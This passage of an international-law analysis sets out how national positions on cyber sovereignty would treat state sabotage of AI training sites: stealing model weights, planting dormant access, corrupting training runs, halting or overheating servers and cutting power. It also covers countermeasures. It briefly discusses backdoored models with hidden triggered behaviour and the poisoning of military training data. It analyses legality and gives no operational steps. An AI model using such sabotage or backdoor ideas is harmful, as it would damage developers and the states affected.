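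The objection about private lawmakers is weaker against national positions, because governments write those themselves. The EU counts more than 100 states that have published views individually or through a group. Most are counted only because they belong to the African Union or the EU, so the total overstates how many have worked out a detailed view of their own. Still, the African Union has 55 members, none of them Western, and its common position on unauthorised access is closer to China's than to Britain's or Canada's.

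The dispute extends to who may attend the meetings. Italy said in July 2026 that Russia had objected to four non-governmental participants, and Britain regretted that scholars from the University of Exeter were among those kept out of the session. In *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), NAIIS, a Russian association for international information security, called the chair's wish to involve such organisations "debatable". NAIIS had itself spoken in favour of a treaty at an informal meeting for these organisations a few days earlier.

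### Operations attributed to the two states

Other governments have accused China and Russia of many intrusions, and both routinely deny them.

| Operation | The accusation | The response |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Personnel Management (OPM), disclosed in 2015 | Hackers took US government personnel and security-clearance records on about 22 million people; US officials blamed China | China denied that the state was involved and blamed criminals |
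| SolarWinds, discovered in 2020 | Russia's foreign intelligence service hid code in a software update sent to thousands of organisations, and used it to spy on US agencies and companies | Russia denied it |
| Volt Typhoon, made public in 2023 | Chinese state hackers kept access to US energy, water, transport and communications networks so that they could disrupt them in a crisis | China denied it, and a Chinese cybersecurity agency blamed a ransomware group |
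| The FSB's 16th Centre, named in July 2026 | Russia's security service spied on French ministries for years and attacked Poland's energy grid | Russia said that it supports the peaceful use of cyberspace under international law |

The most recent accusations came on 13 July 2026, a week before the UN session. The French Foreign Ministry's *Statement of attribution to Russia of malicious cyber activities targeting France* (2026) blamed a unit of the FSB's 16th Centre for targeting email accounts at the armed forces ministry since 2017. CyberScoop's *Secret Blizzard* (2026) reported that European governments also attributed the previous winter's attacks on Poland's grid to the FSB. The EU sanctioned nine people and four organisations, according to European Pravda's *EU exposes multi-year Russian cyber campaign* (2026). Four days later, RIA Novosti (2026) quoted the Russian Foreign Ministry's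 statement in favour of peaceful use. The ministry's spokeswoman had dismissed earlier NATO and EU allegations, saying "no evidence was provided", according to TASS's *MFA denies NATO allegations of Russian meddling in EU elections*.

If the accusations are true, China's conduct conflicts more clearly with its own standard than with Britain's. The OPM breach took place before China published its papers, but "theft of important data and personal information" describes it almost exactly. Under the British view, copying those records was lawful espionage. In a case like Volt Typhoon, hackers who wait inside a water company's network without disturbing it have not yet caused the effects that Canada or New Zealand requires for a violation, whereas China prohibits the entry itself. If they then cut off the water, they would also breach the ban on sabotage that China proposed in 2026.

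Russia's conduct is harder to measure against its own position. SolarWinds involved a hidden function in commercial software. The Russian concept describes such functions as inadmissible, but the concept is a proposal for a future treaty, and Russia does not say in its 2021 submission whether such spying is already unlawful. An attack on a power grid is a clearer case, because Russia has long accepted a voluntary ban on intentional damage to critical infrastructure and wants a binding one.

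China and Russia deny carrying out these operations rather than defending them as lawful. This lets them keep their stated positions without having to explain how the operations fit those positions.

### A strict rule with few stated consequences

China says that unauthorised access is unlawful, but says little about how a victim may respond. The December 2021 paper says states have a right to take "lawful and reasonable measures under the framework of the UN Charter" against infringement. It does not mention countermeasures, reparation or the standard of proof.

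This combination is logically possible because international law separates the rule that forbids an act from the law of state responsibility, which determines which acts count as a state's own, what a wrongdoer owes, and when the victim may take countermeasures. A government can therefore be definite about the rule but evasive about responsibility for breaking it. EU Cyber Direct reports that China considers it unclear exactly how state responsibility applies in cyberspace until states reach consensus. Pavlova and colleagues say that China had a paragraph removed from the final report of the UN talks in 2025. The paragraph covered states' responsibility for proxies, meaning private groups acting from their territory. Yet China's own 2021 paper says that no state may knowingly let others use its territory to undermine another state's security.

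The arrangement clearly benefits China. A strict rule lets it condemn American surveillance, which its 2021 papers criticise in general terms, and supports its control over networks at home. If the rule came with a full set of remedies, every intrusion another state could trace to a Chinese agency would expose China to countermeasures. But a government that feared American retaliation for intrusions it had not committed would have reason to take the same position, so the position alone does not prove bad faith.

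But the two parts are in some tension. China's paper calls a violation of sovereignty "a wrongful act under international law", and such an act normally entitles the victim to take countermeasures. If the United States took countermeasures in response to Volt Typhoon, it could quote the paper to show that the intrusion was unlawful. China would then have to deny responsibility or argue that the ordinary consequences do not yet apply to computers. The second argument would be awkward because China says that sovereignty already applies to them.

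Unlike China, Russia says little about which intrusions are unlawful today, but a good deal about what an accuser must prove and what an injured state may not do in return. A victim of Chinese hacking could therefore rely on China's papers to establish a clear breach, but its remedies would be uncertain. A victim of Russian hacking could cite Russia's submission to show that countermeasures are possible, but not to determine whether the intrusion gave it any right to take them.

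## Which kinds of sabotage of AI training would be unlawful under each position?

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predicted in *Superintelligence Strategy* that if one state made an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, its rivals would respond with preventive sabotage, from covert cyberattacks to military strikes on data centres. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. They called the stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They thought the AI superpowers were already in this position, because ambitious AI projects are relatively easy to disrupt.

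*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a similar scenario, in which AI development stays slow because countries sabotage each other's progress or threaten to. The scenario is stable only if governments can monitor rival projects. Security would have to be strong enough to keep the technology from private groups but weak enough for other states to observe and interfere. Such a policy would therefore involve a lot of spying before any sabotage.

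Washington think tanks have also discussed the idea. In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, assumes for the sake of argument that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at a wide variety of tasks, is close or already exists. Stokes wants American officials to rehearse deciding whether, when and how to intervene against a Chinese AGI project, and recommends preparing to steal the technology if China gets it first. Wilkins (2026) reported in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* that Stokes considers sabotage by physical infiltration or cyberattack, and suggests that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation".

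The closest legal analysis is *"Attacking" Big Data* (Corn and Jensen, 2023), which asks how the United States could lawfully slow China's AI development by corrupting its data. It concludes that carefully designed operations might cross no legal threshold. In their summary for the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, Corn and Jensen compare sabotage to espionage and find no rule that makes sabotage unlawful in itself, though they add that they are not advocating it. Corn also co-wrote the 2017 article that disputed a general rule of sovereignty for cyber operations. The conclusion depends heavily on that view, because a government that accepts the rule must also ask whether each operation violates sovereignty.

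In *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, Kurosaki (2026), a professor of international law in Japan, worries that targets lack protection because no position that requires harm or coercion prohibits stealing weights or corrupting data. Corn and Jensen describe much the same gap in the law but welcome the room for manoeuvre it leaves.

### One training site, six operations

Suppose an agency of state A acts from A's territory against an AI training site in state B. The two states are at peace, and B can prove who was responsible. A private company owns the site and is training a model it hopes to sell. The site has 100,000 chips, roughly the number that 200 megawatts could support at a campus in Abu Dhabi, according to a Reuters estimate cited by TechSpot. At an assumed $2 an hour per chip, leaving them idle for 30 days wastes $144 million of computing time.

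The agency might copy the model's weights, or set up access for A to use later. It might corrupt the training run to make the model worse, or halt the servers for a month without damaging them. It might also wreck the hardware by overheating it, or cut grid power to the site and a nearby town.

No government has said how its position applies to sabotage of AI training, so every entry in the table is inferred from more general wording. "Lawful" means only that A breaks no rule of international law, and the operation would usually still be a crime in B.

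| Operation | No-rule view (Britain) | United States | Effects-based view | Access-based view | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the weights | Lawful | Probably lawful | Lawful on most versions | Unlawful | Unlawful | Unclear |
| Planting dormant access | Lawful | Probably lawful | Lawful until A uses it | Unlawful | Unlawful on the likelier reading | Unclear |
| Corrupting the run | Probably lawful | Unclear | Disputed | Unlawful if A entered B's systems | Unlawful if A entered B's systems | Unclear |
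| Halting the servers for a month | Lawful unless it coerces B | Unclear | Unlawful for Costa Rica and Slovenia, probably lawful for Canada | Unlawful | Unlawful | Unclear |
| Wrecking the hardware | Unlawful if it is force or coerces B | Unlawful if it is force, possibly also below that | Unlawful, possibly force | Unlawful, possibly force | Unlawful | Probably unlawful |
| Cutting power to the site and the town | Probably unlawful | Probably unlawful | Unlawful, possibly force | Unlawful, possibly force | Unlawful | Probably unlawful |

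Russia has published too little for anyone to say with confidence which kinds of sabotage it would consider unlawful. It accepts that borders are inviolable but warns against extending old law to computers, and much of what it says about critical infrastructure appears in a proposed treaty.

Physical infiltration, the other route Stokes mentions, would change some of these entries. The Tallinn Manual's experts agreed that agents who hack a computer while in another country violate that country's sovereignty, although a minority made an exception for pure spying. Britain denied the sovereignty rule only for cyber operations, so its published position does not clearly permit an agent to enter the building and damage equipment by hand.

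### Stolen weights and dormant access

Nobody can recall model weights once they have left the developer's control, and whoever has them can remove the developer's safeguards. Kurosaki therefore considers their theft more serious than the 2015 breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, which a former director of the CIA and NSA called "honorable espionage work". In Kurosaki's view, the stolen personnel records were information about a capability, whereas weights are the capability itself, so a state that loses them loses that capability.

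This overstates the loss. After the theft, the model still runs in state B, and the company has lost only exclusive possession of it. Spies have long taken things that were valuable because they were secret, such as weapon designs. When a British official said in 2022 that copying classified documents is lawful, the answer did not depend on the amount copied, and it is hard to see why it should depend on the value. The effects-based view generally leads to the same result, because the servers keep working undamaged.

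Kurosaki suggests that stealing model weights could still violate sovereignty. Some scholars think that any harm beyond the trivial can do so, and a government that restricts exports of weights on national security grounds has shown that it doesn't regard their loss as trivial. The American evidence is mixed, because the Biden administration introduced the first export control on advanced weights but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. The argument would also apply to most other valuable secrets, so a government that accepted it for weights would struggle to keep treating other espionage as lawful.

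State B has a much better claim on the access-based view, because the entry is unlawful whatever A takes. If A were China, B could cite China's own ban on computer-enabled espionage. Austria's position is less certain. Kurosaki thinks Austria's 2024 paper covers industrial espionage, for instance at a chip manufacturer, and asks why a training site should be any different. Kułaga reads Austria's position as making a limited intrusion unlawful only if it impairs the functioning of infrastructure, which would exclude a theft that disturbed nothing.

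A strict ban on access would also cause problems for anyone relying on mutual sabotage to keep the peace. Satellite pictures may show how large a site is, but not how good its models are. To learn whether a rival was close to a breakthrough, a government would probably have to break into the rival's systems, which would already be unlawful before it sabotaged anything.

Dormant access causes even less harm than theft at first, since A takes nothing. It is arguably more alarming, because A could later use it to stop or ruin the site. On the effects-based view, B may have to wait until that happens to claim a violation. Discovery might change the analysis, because a careful company would probably stop training while it searched its machines and might replace equipment it no longer trusted. B could argue that the intrusion caused these losses, and Canada counts a need to replace hardware as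 significant harm. A would reply that the company chose to be cautious. The published positions do not settle which argument is right.

### Is a corrupted model a loss of functionality?

Suppose the corrupted run finishes on time, but the model is much worse at writing software than the company expected. The chips, cooling and operating systems all work, and nothing needs repair. On the effects-based view, B's claim depends largely on whether the model's poor performance amounts to a loss of functionality.

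A could argue that nothing has lost a function, because the servers carried out their computations and the model is a new product that never worked better than it does now.

A steelworks is a better comparison. If someone interferes with its controls so that a month's steel comes out brittle, the works has malfunctioned even if its furnaces are intact, because its purpose is to make usable steel. Likewise, a training site exists to produce a model of a certain quality, and it could not do so during the run. Costa Rica's position partly supports this argument because it counts the functionality of databases as well as machines. Slovenia's position also helps because it counts temporary losses. B's case is strongest if the company has to discard the model and repeat the run.

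The argument weakens as the damage becomes subtler. A model that is 2 per cent worse still does most of what the company built it to do, and many governments that hold the effects-based view disregard negligible effects. State A would probably prefer subtle damage, since the company is less likely to notice it. Training runs can also go badly without sabotage, so the company may blame its own engineers.

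Kurosaki discusses a model that behaves normally until particular circumstances trigger harmful behaviour that someone has hidden in it. Such a model is arguably impaired from the start, but its owner cannot show this until the behaviour appears, perhaps years later. Kurosaki concludes that the effects-based view protects the victim mostly after the harm is done. The problem seems to be more about proof than law, since a bridge with a half-cut cable is already damaged even if traffic still crosses it. If B's experts found the hidden behaviour before anyone triggered it, B would have a reasonable claim.

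Schneier on Security's *Fast16 Malware* (2026) describes a program that did something similar to scientific computing. The program, probably American, was used against Iran years before Stuxnet, the better-known malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges. It silently altered the results of high-precision calculations and physical simulations, which could cause anything from faulty research to catastrophic damage to real equipment. Under the effects-based view, whether the alteration was unlawful would depend on what the victims did with the wrong results. Their government would have a claim if they built a machine that broke, but might not if they only published a mistaken paper.

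The access-based view avoids these problems whenever A has entered B's systems, because the entry itself is the breach. Kurosaki regards this as the view's main advantage. But developers collect much of their data from outside their own networks. If the corrupted data came from a public source, A could have spoiled the model without entering the training site, and a rule against unauthorised access would not protect B. The French position might, because it also covers any effects produced on French territory by digital means.

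Under the no-rule view, B would have to show force or coercion. Corn and Jensen think corrupting data is unlikely to amount to force. Kurosaki adds that secretly manipulating training data does not deprive a state of its freedom to choose a policy, and so falls outside the British account of non-intervention. That is probably right for a commercial model, but less clear if A aims to make B's government give up on AI.

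### Does halting a private company's training coerce a state?

A month-long halt is easier to assess under a rule of sovereignty than under non-intervention. Servers that cannot run have lost functionality, so Costa Rica and Slovenia would presumably find a violation. Canada would ask whether anyone had to repair or replace physical components. The Czech Republic's *Position paper on the application of international law in cyberspace* sets a still higher threshold, requiring a significant impact on the economy or another public interest. A loss of $144 million might be disastrous for the company but would be negligible in a large economy.

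Non-intervention protects the decisions of governments, and B's government did not decide to train this model. According to Corn and Jensen, whether the data are public or private may affect whether the operation touches a matter reserved to the state. It has little bearing on whether the operation is coercive, which depends on the outcome A intends. The operation may be coercive if A wants to dictate B's conduct or deprive it of a protected choice.

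If A halts the servers only to give its own companies a month's lead, it puts no pressure on B's government and, on the no-rule view, probably breaks no rule. If A halts them to make B abandon advanced AI, it is trying to change B's national policy, so B has a much stronger claim of intervention, even though the company suffers the same loss.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction is hard to defend because a threat can deter a rival only if the rival knows about it and knows how to avoid it. A would in effect be telling B to give up its bid for dominance or see its projects disabled. Such a demand backed by a threat should count as coercion even on the narrow reading, provided that B is entitled to choose its own AI policy, a right China claimed for every country in July 2026. If A threatened to destroy the site, it might also breach the UN Charter's ban on threats of force. Secret, unclaimed sabotage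 is easier to defend, but it deters less.

The Czech government describes a coercive act as one that intentionally aims to influence a state's free will and choice. It would look beyond A's motive and also consider whether the sabotage caused B to change its behaviour. B may find this hard to show if it never learns of the sabotage or continues with its AI policy regardless. Braverman was readier to find coercion in disruption without a demand, but her economic examples concern systems that serve a whole economy. One company's training site is not comparable unless B's economy is unusually dependent on it.

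The result also depends on what else the data centre is used for. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) reports that a fire at a Strasbourg data centre in 2021 took more than 3.6 million webpages offline, and that some banks in the United Arab Emirates reported outages after the 2026 attacks on Amazon's data centres there. A site used only for training has no such customers. If the servers A halted also ran payment systems for much of the country, Britain could reasonably regard the halt as an intervention, even though A was interested only in the model.

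The US response is harder to predict. Krass's warning about using loss of control as a test of coercion suggests that the Defense Department might not find a prohibited intervention where Britain did. The United States might still call the halt unlawful, since it accepts that some operations that fall short of prohibited intervention could be unlawful.

### When does damage become force?

According to Dawn's *Cyber operations and international law*, states generally agree that a cyber operation is a prohibited use of force if its effects are comparable to those of a kinetic act, and some would also count a loss of functionality without material damage. For those states, halting a company's AI training servers for a month could in principle be a use of force, although they would probably want more serious consequences than one company's lost computing time.

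Overheating that ruins thousands of chips comes much closer to conventional force. Few people would hesitate to call it a use of force if A had done the same damage with a small bomb. Losing a tenth of the site's chips, at an assumed $30,000 each, would cost $300 million, about twice as much as the month of idleness. But the kind of harm matters as well as the cost. Under Canada's test, A might violate sovereignty by destroying a few million dollars' worth of chips, but not by wasting $144 million of computing time.

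The Czech government judges whether an operation is a use of force by factors from the Tallinn Manual, including how severe, immediate and direct the effects are and whether the operation has a military character. Chips that fail because of A's code are a direct and measurable loss from an invasive operation. But nobody is hurt, and the target is commercial. B would have a good but not certain case that A used force.

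Stuxnet is the closest precedent. The code became public in 2010, and most accounts attribute it to the United States and Israel. It damaged about a thousand centrifuges at Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. Like the overheating in state B, it broke expensive machines and hurt nobody, and it was apparently meant to delay a programme that other governments feared. Corn and Jensen report that many people consider it a use of force but that no state has said so.

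A government planning to wreck a training site could take only a little comfort from that silence. No state has admitted responsibility for Stuxnet, so none has openly defended it as lawful. Iran's silence is also ambiguous, because a government that calls an attack a use of force may come under pressure to retaliate. Natanz also belonged to a state programme, and the UN Security Council had ordered Iran to suspend enrichment, whereas the site in B is private and no comparable order forbids the company to train its model. A therefore has less excuse for destroying the chips, but B may find it harder to show that the attack interfered with a government decision.

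Whether the damage counts as force matters most under the no-rule view. If overheating the chips is not force and does not coerce B, A has broken no rule by destroying property worth hundreds of millions of dollars. A British lawyer would therefore have a strong reason to call the damage force. Supporters of a rule of sovereignty can leave the question open, because the physical damage already makes the operation unlawful under that rule.

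B would still probably have no right to respond with force. The Czech government calls an operation an armed attack only if its scale and effects are as grave as those of a conventional attack, and mentions fatalities, damage and destruction. Ruined chips in an otherwise undamaged building are probably not grave enough. The case for calling the operation an armed attack would be much stronger if a fire spread through the site and killed people.

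Cutting the power is the easiest of the six operations to condemn, mainly because the town would lose power too. The Czech paper gives a severe outage affecting thousands of households as an example of a violation of sovereignty. Braverman also includes cutting power among her examples of possible prohibited interventions. Corn and Jensen cite a power failure at an Iranian uranium site, which they attribute to Israel, as an example of sabotage short of war.

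A might argue that it meant only to stop the training and that the town's blackout was a side effect. This argument is unlikely to help under Britain's reading of coercion, because B has lost control over its energy supply whatever A intended. It could help with the United States, because Krass's doubts about the loss-of-control test concerned unintended effects of this kind. A would have more difficulty with Article 2(4) if patients died because the local hospital lost power. Australia's test counts consequences that A could reasonably have expected, even if A did not want them.

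### A military project

If the company is training the model for B's armed forces, B has a stronger legal case in peacetime. The Tallinn Manual's experts include key defence activities among the governmental functions they would protect even without damage, and Canada also lists national defence. Corrupting the training run could therefore violate sovereignty even if B could not show a loss of functionality. B could also argue more easily that A had interfered with a decision of the state, because B's government had chosen to build the model. The military purpose would not make copying the weights any more unlawful, since spies have traditionally sought military secrets.

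UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* explains that in an armed conflict, a data centre with both civilian and military users may become a lawful target. To qualify, it must make an effective contribution to military action, and its destruction must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances. Military work that gave the site extra protection in peacetime could therefore expose it to bombing in a war.

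It may be hard to know what work a site does. Google says that the Pentagon uses its general public cloud as well as isolated networks, depending on how sensitive the data are. An outsider may be unable to tell whether a server holds a student's homework or air force research (The Intercept, 2026). Under the Czech position, if there is doubt in wartime, infrastructure that normally serves civilians is presumed not to be helping the enemy's military action. In peacetime, B could benefit from the uncertainty by saying after an attack that the site had been doing defence work all along, though it would probably have to reveal some of that work to be believed.

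### A site in a third country

Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centres may attract adversaries who want to harm rivals. If B's company trains its model in state C, the company still bears the loss, but the rule of sovereignty mainly protects C. The access-based view leads to the same result, because the African Union refers to infrastructure located on a foreign state's territory. Austria's exception for data stored abroad concerns government data in a data embassy, not a company's weights.

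B could still claim unlawful intervention if A was trying to change B's policy, because the rule against intervention protects a state's decisions no matter where the pressure is applied. Otherwise B may have suffered most of the economic damage but have no legal claim of its own. C would have a claim but less reason to press it, since it may have lost only a month of the site's business and may not want a quarrel with A over a foreign company's model. C would have more reason to press a claim if A cut the power, because C's own people would lose electricity.

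The host state is also central under the law on the use of force. Iran attacked data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in 2026, and Just Security concluded that its bombardment of those countries had undeniably begun an armed conflict with both. In April, an officer of Iran's Revolutionary Guard threatened to destroy a $30 billion OpenAI campus in Abu Dhabi if the United States carried out its threats to attack Iranian civilian infrastructure, according to The Next Web's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI's $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026). Iran wanted to influence the United States, but carrying out the threat would have meant using force against the Emirates.

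### Critical infrastructure

Britain designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in 2024 and plans to treat them as essential services. In domestic law, such designations require operators to reduce risks and report incidents. Tsvetelina van Benthem suggests in *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that these designations may also affect how obligations derived from state sovereignty apply.

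B cannot make A's operation unlawful simply by adding the training site to a national list. If it could, any government could bind other states by its own decision. But the designation can serve as evidence. Under the Czech test, B has to show a significant impact, and its claim will be more believable if it called the site critical before the attack than if it did so only afterwards. B would still have to prove the impact, which may be very small if it has fifty designated sites and one stops for a month.

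The designation is less useful to Britain itself, because it might help to interpret a rule of sovereignty that Britain denies exists. Britain could instead use it to support a claim of intervention. Braverman's list of sectors was incomplete, and a later Attorney General could add data centres. Even then, Britain would have to show coercion, which the designation would not help to prove.

The Czech paper quotes a voluntary norm for UN members from the 2015 report of the UN expert group. Under the norm, a state should not conduct or knowingly support cyber activity that "intentionally damages critical infrastructure" or otherwise impairs its use in providing services to the public. Cutting power to the town fits best. Overheating the chips also fits if the site counts as critical infrastructure. Copying the weights and planting dormant access do not fit, because they don't damage or impair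 anything.

It is less clear whether the UN norm covers halting or corrupting the training. A data centre where millions of people use finished models plainly provides a service to the public, but a site training a model that nobody uses yet may not. The norm also covers only activity "contrary to its obligations under international law", so a government that believes it may lawfully halt a private company's servers could say that the norm does not apply. On that reading the norm would add little to existing law, which is a reason to doubt that its drafters meant it so narrowly, but the wording allows it. The ban on sabotage that China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs proposed in July 2026 has no such condition, and its list of protected sectors is open-ended. If state A were China, B could object to the halting of the servers more easily by citing this ban than by citing the UN norm, though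 it would still have to persuade others that a commercial training site is critical.

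## Could a government justify sabotage that would otherwise be unlawful?

A state that breaks a rule of international law can avoid responsibility if it has a recognised justification. The International Law Commission listed the general ones in its *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). Those most likely to cover sabotage of AI training are countermeasures, necessity and self-defence.

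Countermeasures, necessity and self-defence are all ill-suited to justifying preventive sabotage. In the stand-off that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, states stop a rival's bid for dominance before it succeeds. States can take countermeasures only in response to a wrong that has already happened. Necessity and self-defence can apply earlier, but only against a danger that is close and fairly certain.

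### What a countermeasure requires

Suppose B's intelligence service steals a model's weights from a company in A and gives them to the company that runs the training site in B. A wants to respond by halting that site's servers for a month.

Under the Commission's articles, A may take countermeasures only if B has committed a wrongful act, meaning conduct that is attributable to B under international law and breaches an obligation owed to A. A must first call on B to stop the breach and repair the damage. It must also announce its decision to take countermeasures and offer to negotiate. The countermeasures must be commensurate with the injury, must not involve force, and must end once B has complied with its obligations.

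If A is wrong about the breach, A has itself acted unlawfully, according to the International Law Commission's draft commentary (2001). A group of Chinese and European lawyers agreed that good faith is no excuse (Chen, Coco and colleagues, *Countermeasures in Cyberspace*, 2024). Attribution is particularly difficult because the stolen weights might reach B's company through criminals with no link to B's government. In the Czech Republic's view, a state may skip advance notice in urgent cases but must still first attribute the operation it is responding to.

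The ban on force rules out some kinds of sabotage. Dias (2024) concludes in *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace* that even minor uses of force cannot be countermeasures. If overheating the chips counts as force, A may not overheat them in response to theft, however valuable the stolen weights were.

Proportionality is harder to judge. In 1997 the International Court of Justice ruled that Czechoslovakia's diversion of the Danube was a disproportionate response to Hungary's failure to carry out a treaty on joint dams. The Court did not question the right to take countermeasures. If the stolen model cost A's company $150 million to train, a halt that wastes $144 million of computing time looks roughly commensurate, though A must also weigh the importance of the rights on each side. The United States, Ireland and Japan would also consider what is needed to make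 the other state comply. Dias objects that this could excuse responses more serious than the original wrong.

A countermeasure should also be as reversible as possible. If A halts servers, it can restart them, but it cannot restore a training run that it has corrupted at B's company. A halt is therefore the safer choice, though it is still an attack on a private company. The Commission accepted that companies may lose business or even go bankrupt as a side effect of countermeasures, but targeting a particular company is different. Chen and colleagues note that Denmark does not necessarily exclude measures directed at private parties.

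If B's company trains its model in state C, A would wrong C by halting the servers there, because A's justification applies only to B and C has done nothing to A. A could answer that C knowingly let B use its territory for unlawful acts, but A would have to prove this, and Britain, for one, doubts that states have a binding duty to prevent such use. For governments that accept a rule of sovereignty, a training site abroad is therefore legally safer from countermeasures than one at home.

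### Training a model is not a wrongful act

In the example, A is responding to theft. If B's company had trained a powerful model with its own chips and data, A would have no unlawful act to counter, because no general rule of international law forbids a state or its companies from training such a model.

Training the model would probably not be a wrongful act even if the model were a weapon. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice held that no rule limits how heavily a state may arm itself, except limits the state has accepted. If a treaty limited AI training, a party that exceeded the limit would be committing a wrongful act. Without such a treaty, State A would need to identify a different breach to justify sabotage.

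A might accuse B of threatening force. That would be plausible if B's leaders had said they would use the finished model to attack A, but an ambition to dominate AI is not a threat of force. A might instead argue that B is failing to prevent a dangerous project from harming other countries. But under the Commission's articles, a state breaches a duty to prevent an event only when the event occurs, so A could not rely on this breach until the harm it wants to avoid had happened.

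A also cannot justify acting early by claiming that B is about to do something unlawful. Chen and colleagues agree that countermeasures can never be pre-emptive, even when a wrongful act is imminent. Michael Schmitt, who directed the Tallinn Manual project, is slightly more permissive. The Lieber Institute's *Reflections on the DoD General Counsel's Cyber Law Address* (2023), which he wrote, treats both imminent and ongoing operations as possible grounds for countermeasures. The difference doesn't help A, because completing a training run would be no more unlawful than starting it.

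A countermeasure need not resemble the breach it answers, so a state may respond to a non-cyber breach by cyber means. If B were unlawfully occupying part of A's territory, A could in principle halt an AI training site to make B withdraw. Governments that compete over AI often have other legal disputes, so one may be able to point to an earlier breach by the other.

But A could then use the halt only to make B withdraw. A would have to release the servers when B left, even if B's company was a week from finishing its model. The same limit applies to theft. Once B had deleted the stolen weights and paid compensation, continued fear of B's progress would not justify keeping the site offline. A government whose aim is to delay a rival's AI needs a different justification.

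### How the rule of sovereignty affects the right to respond

A broad rule of sovereignty makes more sabotage unlawful, but it also makes more of the earlier intrusions unlawful, which gives victims more grounds for countermeasures. The no-rule view has the opposite effect. The table applies this to A's response to the theft.

| View of sovereignty | Did B commit a wrong by stealing the weights? | Does A need a justification for the halt? | Can A use countermeasures? |
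|---|---|---|---|
| No-rule view (Britain) | No | Only if the halt coerces B | No |
| Effects-based view (as Costa Rica or Slovenia states it) | Probably not | Yes | Probably not |
| Access-based view (African Union) | Yes | Yes | Yes, if A meets the other conditions |

The effects-based view is the least favourable to A. The theft causes no damage, so A has suffered no breach. The halt takes away the servers' functionality, so A needs a justification that it does not have. On the access-based view, A at least has a remedy.

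Under the no-rule view, A is free to halt the servers merely to slow B's company down, but it may be less free to bargain. If A told B's government that the servers would stay offline until the government deleted the stolen weights, A would be using pressure to change a government decision. B could call this a prohibited intervention, and A could not defend it as a response to an unlawful theft, because on this view the theft was not unlawful.

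Schmitt points out that Britain has the same difficulty when it is the victim, and Kurosaki applies the point to military AI. In April 2023, Britain hosted a trial in which British, American and Australian drones worked together and the three countries retrained AI models in flight. If an adversary had stolen or poisoned the training data, Britain would have had no clear basis for calling the intrusion a violation of sovereignty, and so no clear basis for countermeasures.

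The trade-off applies less clearly to some governments that hold the access-based view. China and the African Union, which recognise the most prior wrongs, do not mention countermeasures in their published positions. Brazil has questioned whether the Commission went beyond existing custom on countermeasures. France, by contrast, accepts both a broad rule and countermeasures.

China told the UN in 2017 that states should avoid introducing countermeasures into cyberspace. Chen and colleagues report that China no longer strongly opposes countermeasures, partly because it may need the doctrine to defend its anti-foreign-sanctions law. The Chinese lawyers in the group were still unsure whether cyber countermeasures are currently permitted, since states have not agreed on how the safeguards against abuse apply.

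A disagreement about sovereignty can also make a dispute worse. If B believes the theft was ordinary spying, it will regard halting the servers as the first unlawful act and may take countermeasures of its own. No court has decided which view of sovereignty is right for remote intrusions, so each side would be acting without knowing whether a court would later agree with it.

### Secret countermeasures

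Most governments that have addressed the point agree, at least in part, with Britain's 2018 view that a state need not always warn its target. Chen and colleagues cite Britain, France, the Netherlands, Israel, Norway, Sweden and Costa Rica for the view that a state may omit notice in urgent cases, and Austria and the Czech Republic take a similar view. The US Defense Department has also said that notice could let the target defeat the measure. According to Schmitt, no state that had spoken directly on the issue by April 2023 insisted on notice in such cases.

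The Commission's articles require a state to demand that the other state comply, and separately to announce the countermeasure and offer to negotiate. The exception for urgent cases covers only the announcement and the offer. The Chinese and European lawyers both concluded that A would still have to tell B it knew about the theft and wanted it put right. A could keep the method and timing of the countermeasure secret.

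They also expected A to notify B afterwards. The Chinese lawyers wanted A to give notice during the operation or promptly after it, and thought the target must be able to perceive even an urgent countermeasure. Countermeasures are meant to induce a government to obey the law, and they cannot do that if the government does not notice them.

Secretly corrupting a training run is therefore a poor countermeasure. If the company blames its own engineers for the disappointing model, B's government is under no pressure to return anything. The sabotage does slow a competitor, but that is not a lawful purpose for a countermeasure. Visibly halting the run and making a clear demand comes much closer to what the law allows, although it also gives the company a reason to search its systems for whatever A used to get in.

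### Sabotage on behalf of an ally

If a foreign agency steals valuable model weights from a small country that lacks the means to retaliate, that country might ask a more capable ally to sabotage the agency's training site. The ally's right to take countermeasures is doubtful, because it has not suffered a breach itself.

In *States' Discourse on Third-Party and Collective Countermeasures in Cyberspace*, Delerue distinguishes collective countermeasures from third-party countermeasures. An ally takes collective countermeasures at the victim's request, whatever obligation was breached. Third-party countermeasures respond to the breach of an obligation owed to a group of states or to the whole international community, such as the ban on aggression.

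By June 2025, 11 of the 33 states with published positions had commented on either kind.

| Government | At the victim's request | For breaches owed to a group or to all states |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia (2019, 2021) | Wanted the law to allow them, then treated them as permitted | No view stated |
| Ireland and Costa Rica (2023) | Permitted | Permitted |
| New Zealand (2020) | Open to them in limited circumstances | No view stated |
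| Poland (2022), Austria (2024), Colombia (2025) | No view stated | Permitted |
| Denmark (2023) | Unclear | In favour |
| Britain (2022) | Unclear | Unclear |
| France (2019), Canada (2022) | Not permitted | No view stated |

Stealing a company's weights wrongs at most one country. Austria says cyber activities would rarely breach an obligation owed to all states, and gives as an example of such a breach a campaign inciting violence aimed at destroying an ethnic or religious group. The support from Poland, Austria and Colombia would therefore not help the ally. Even Ireland's position is narrower than the table suggests, because Ireland permits such measures only in limited circumstances and particularly has in mind violations of fundamental norms.

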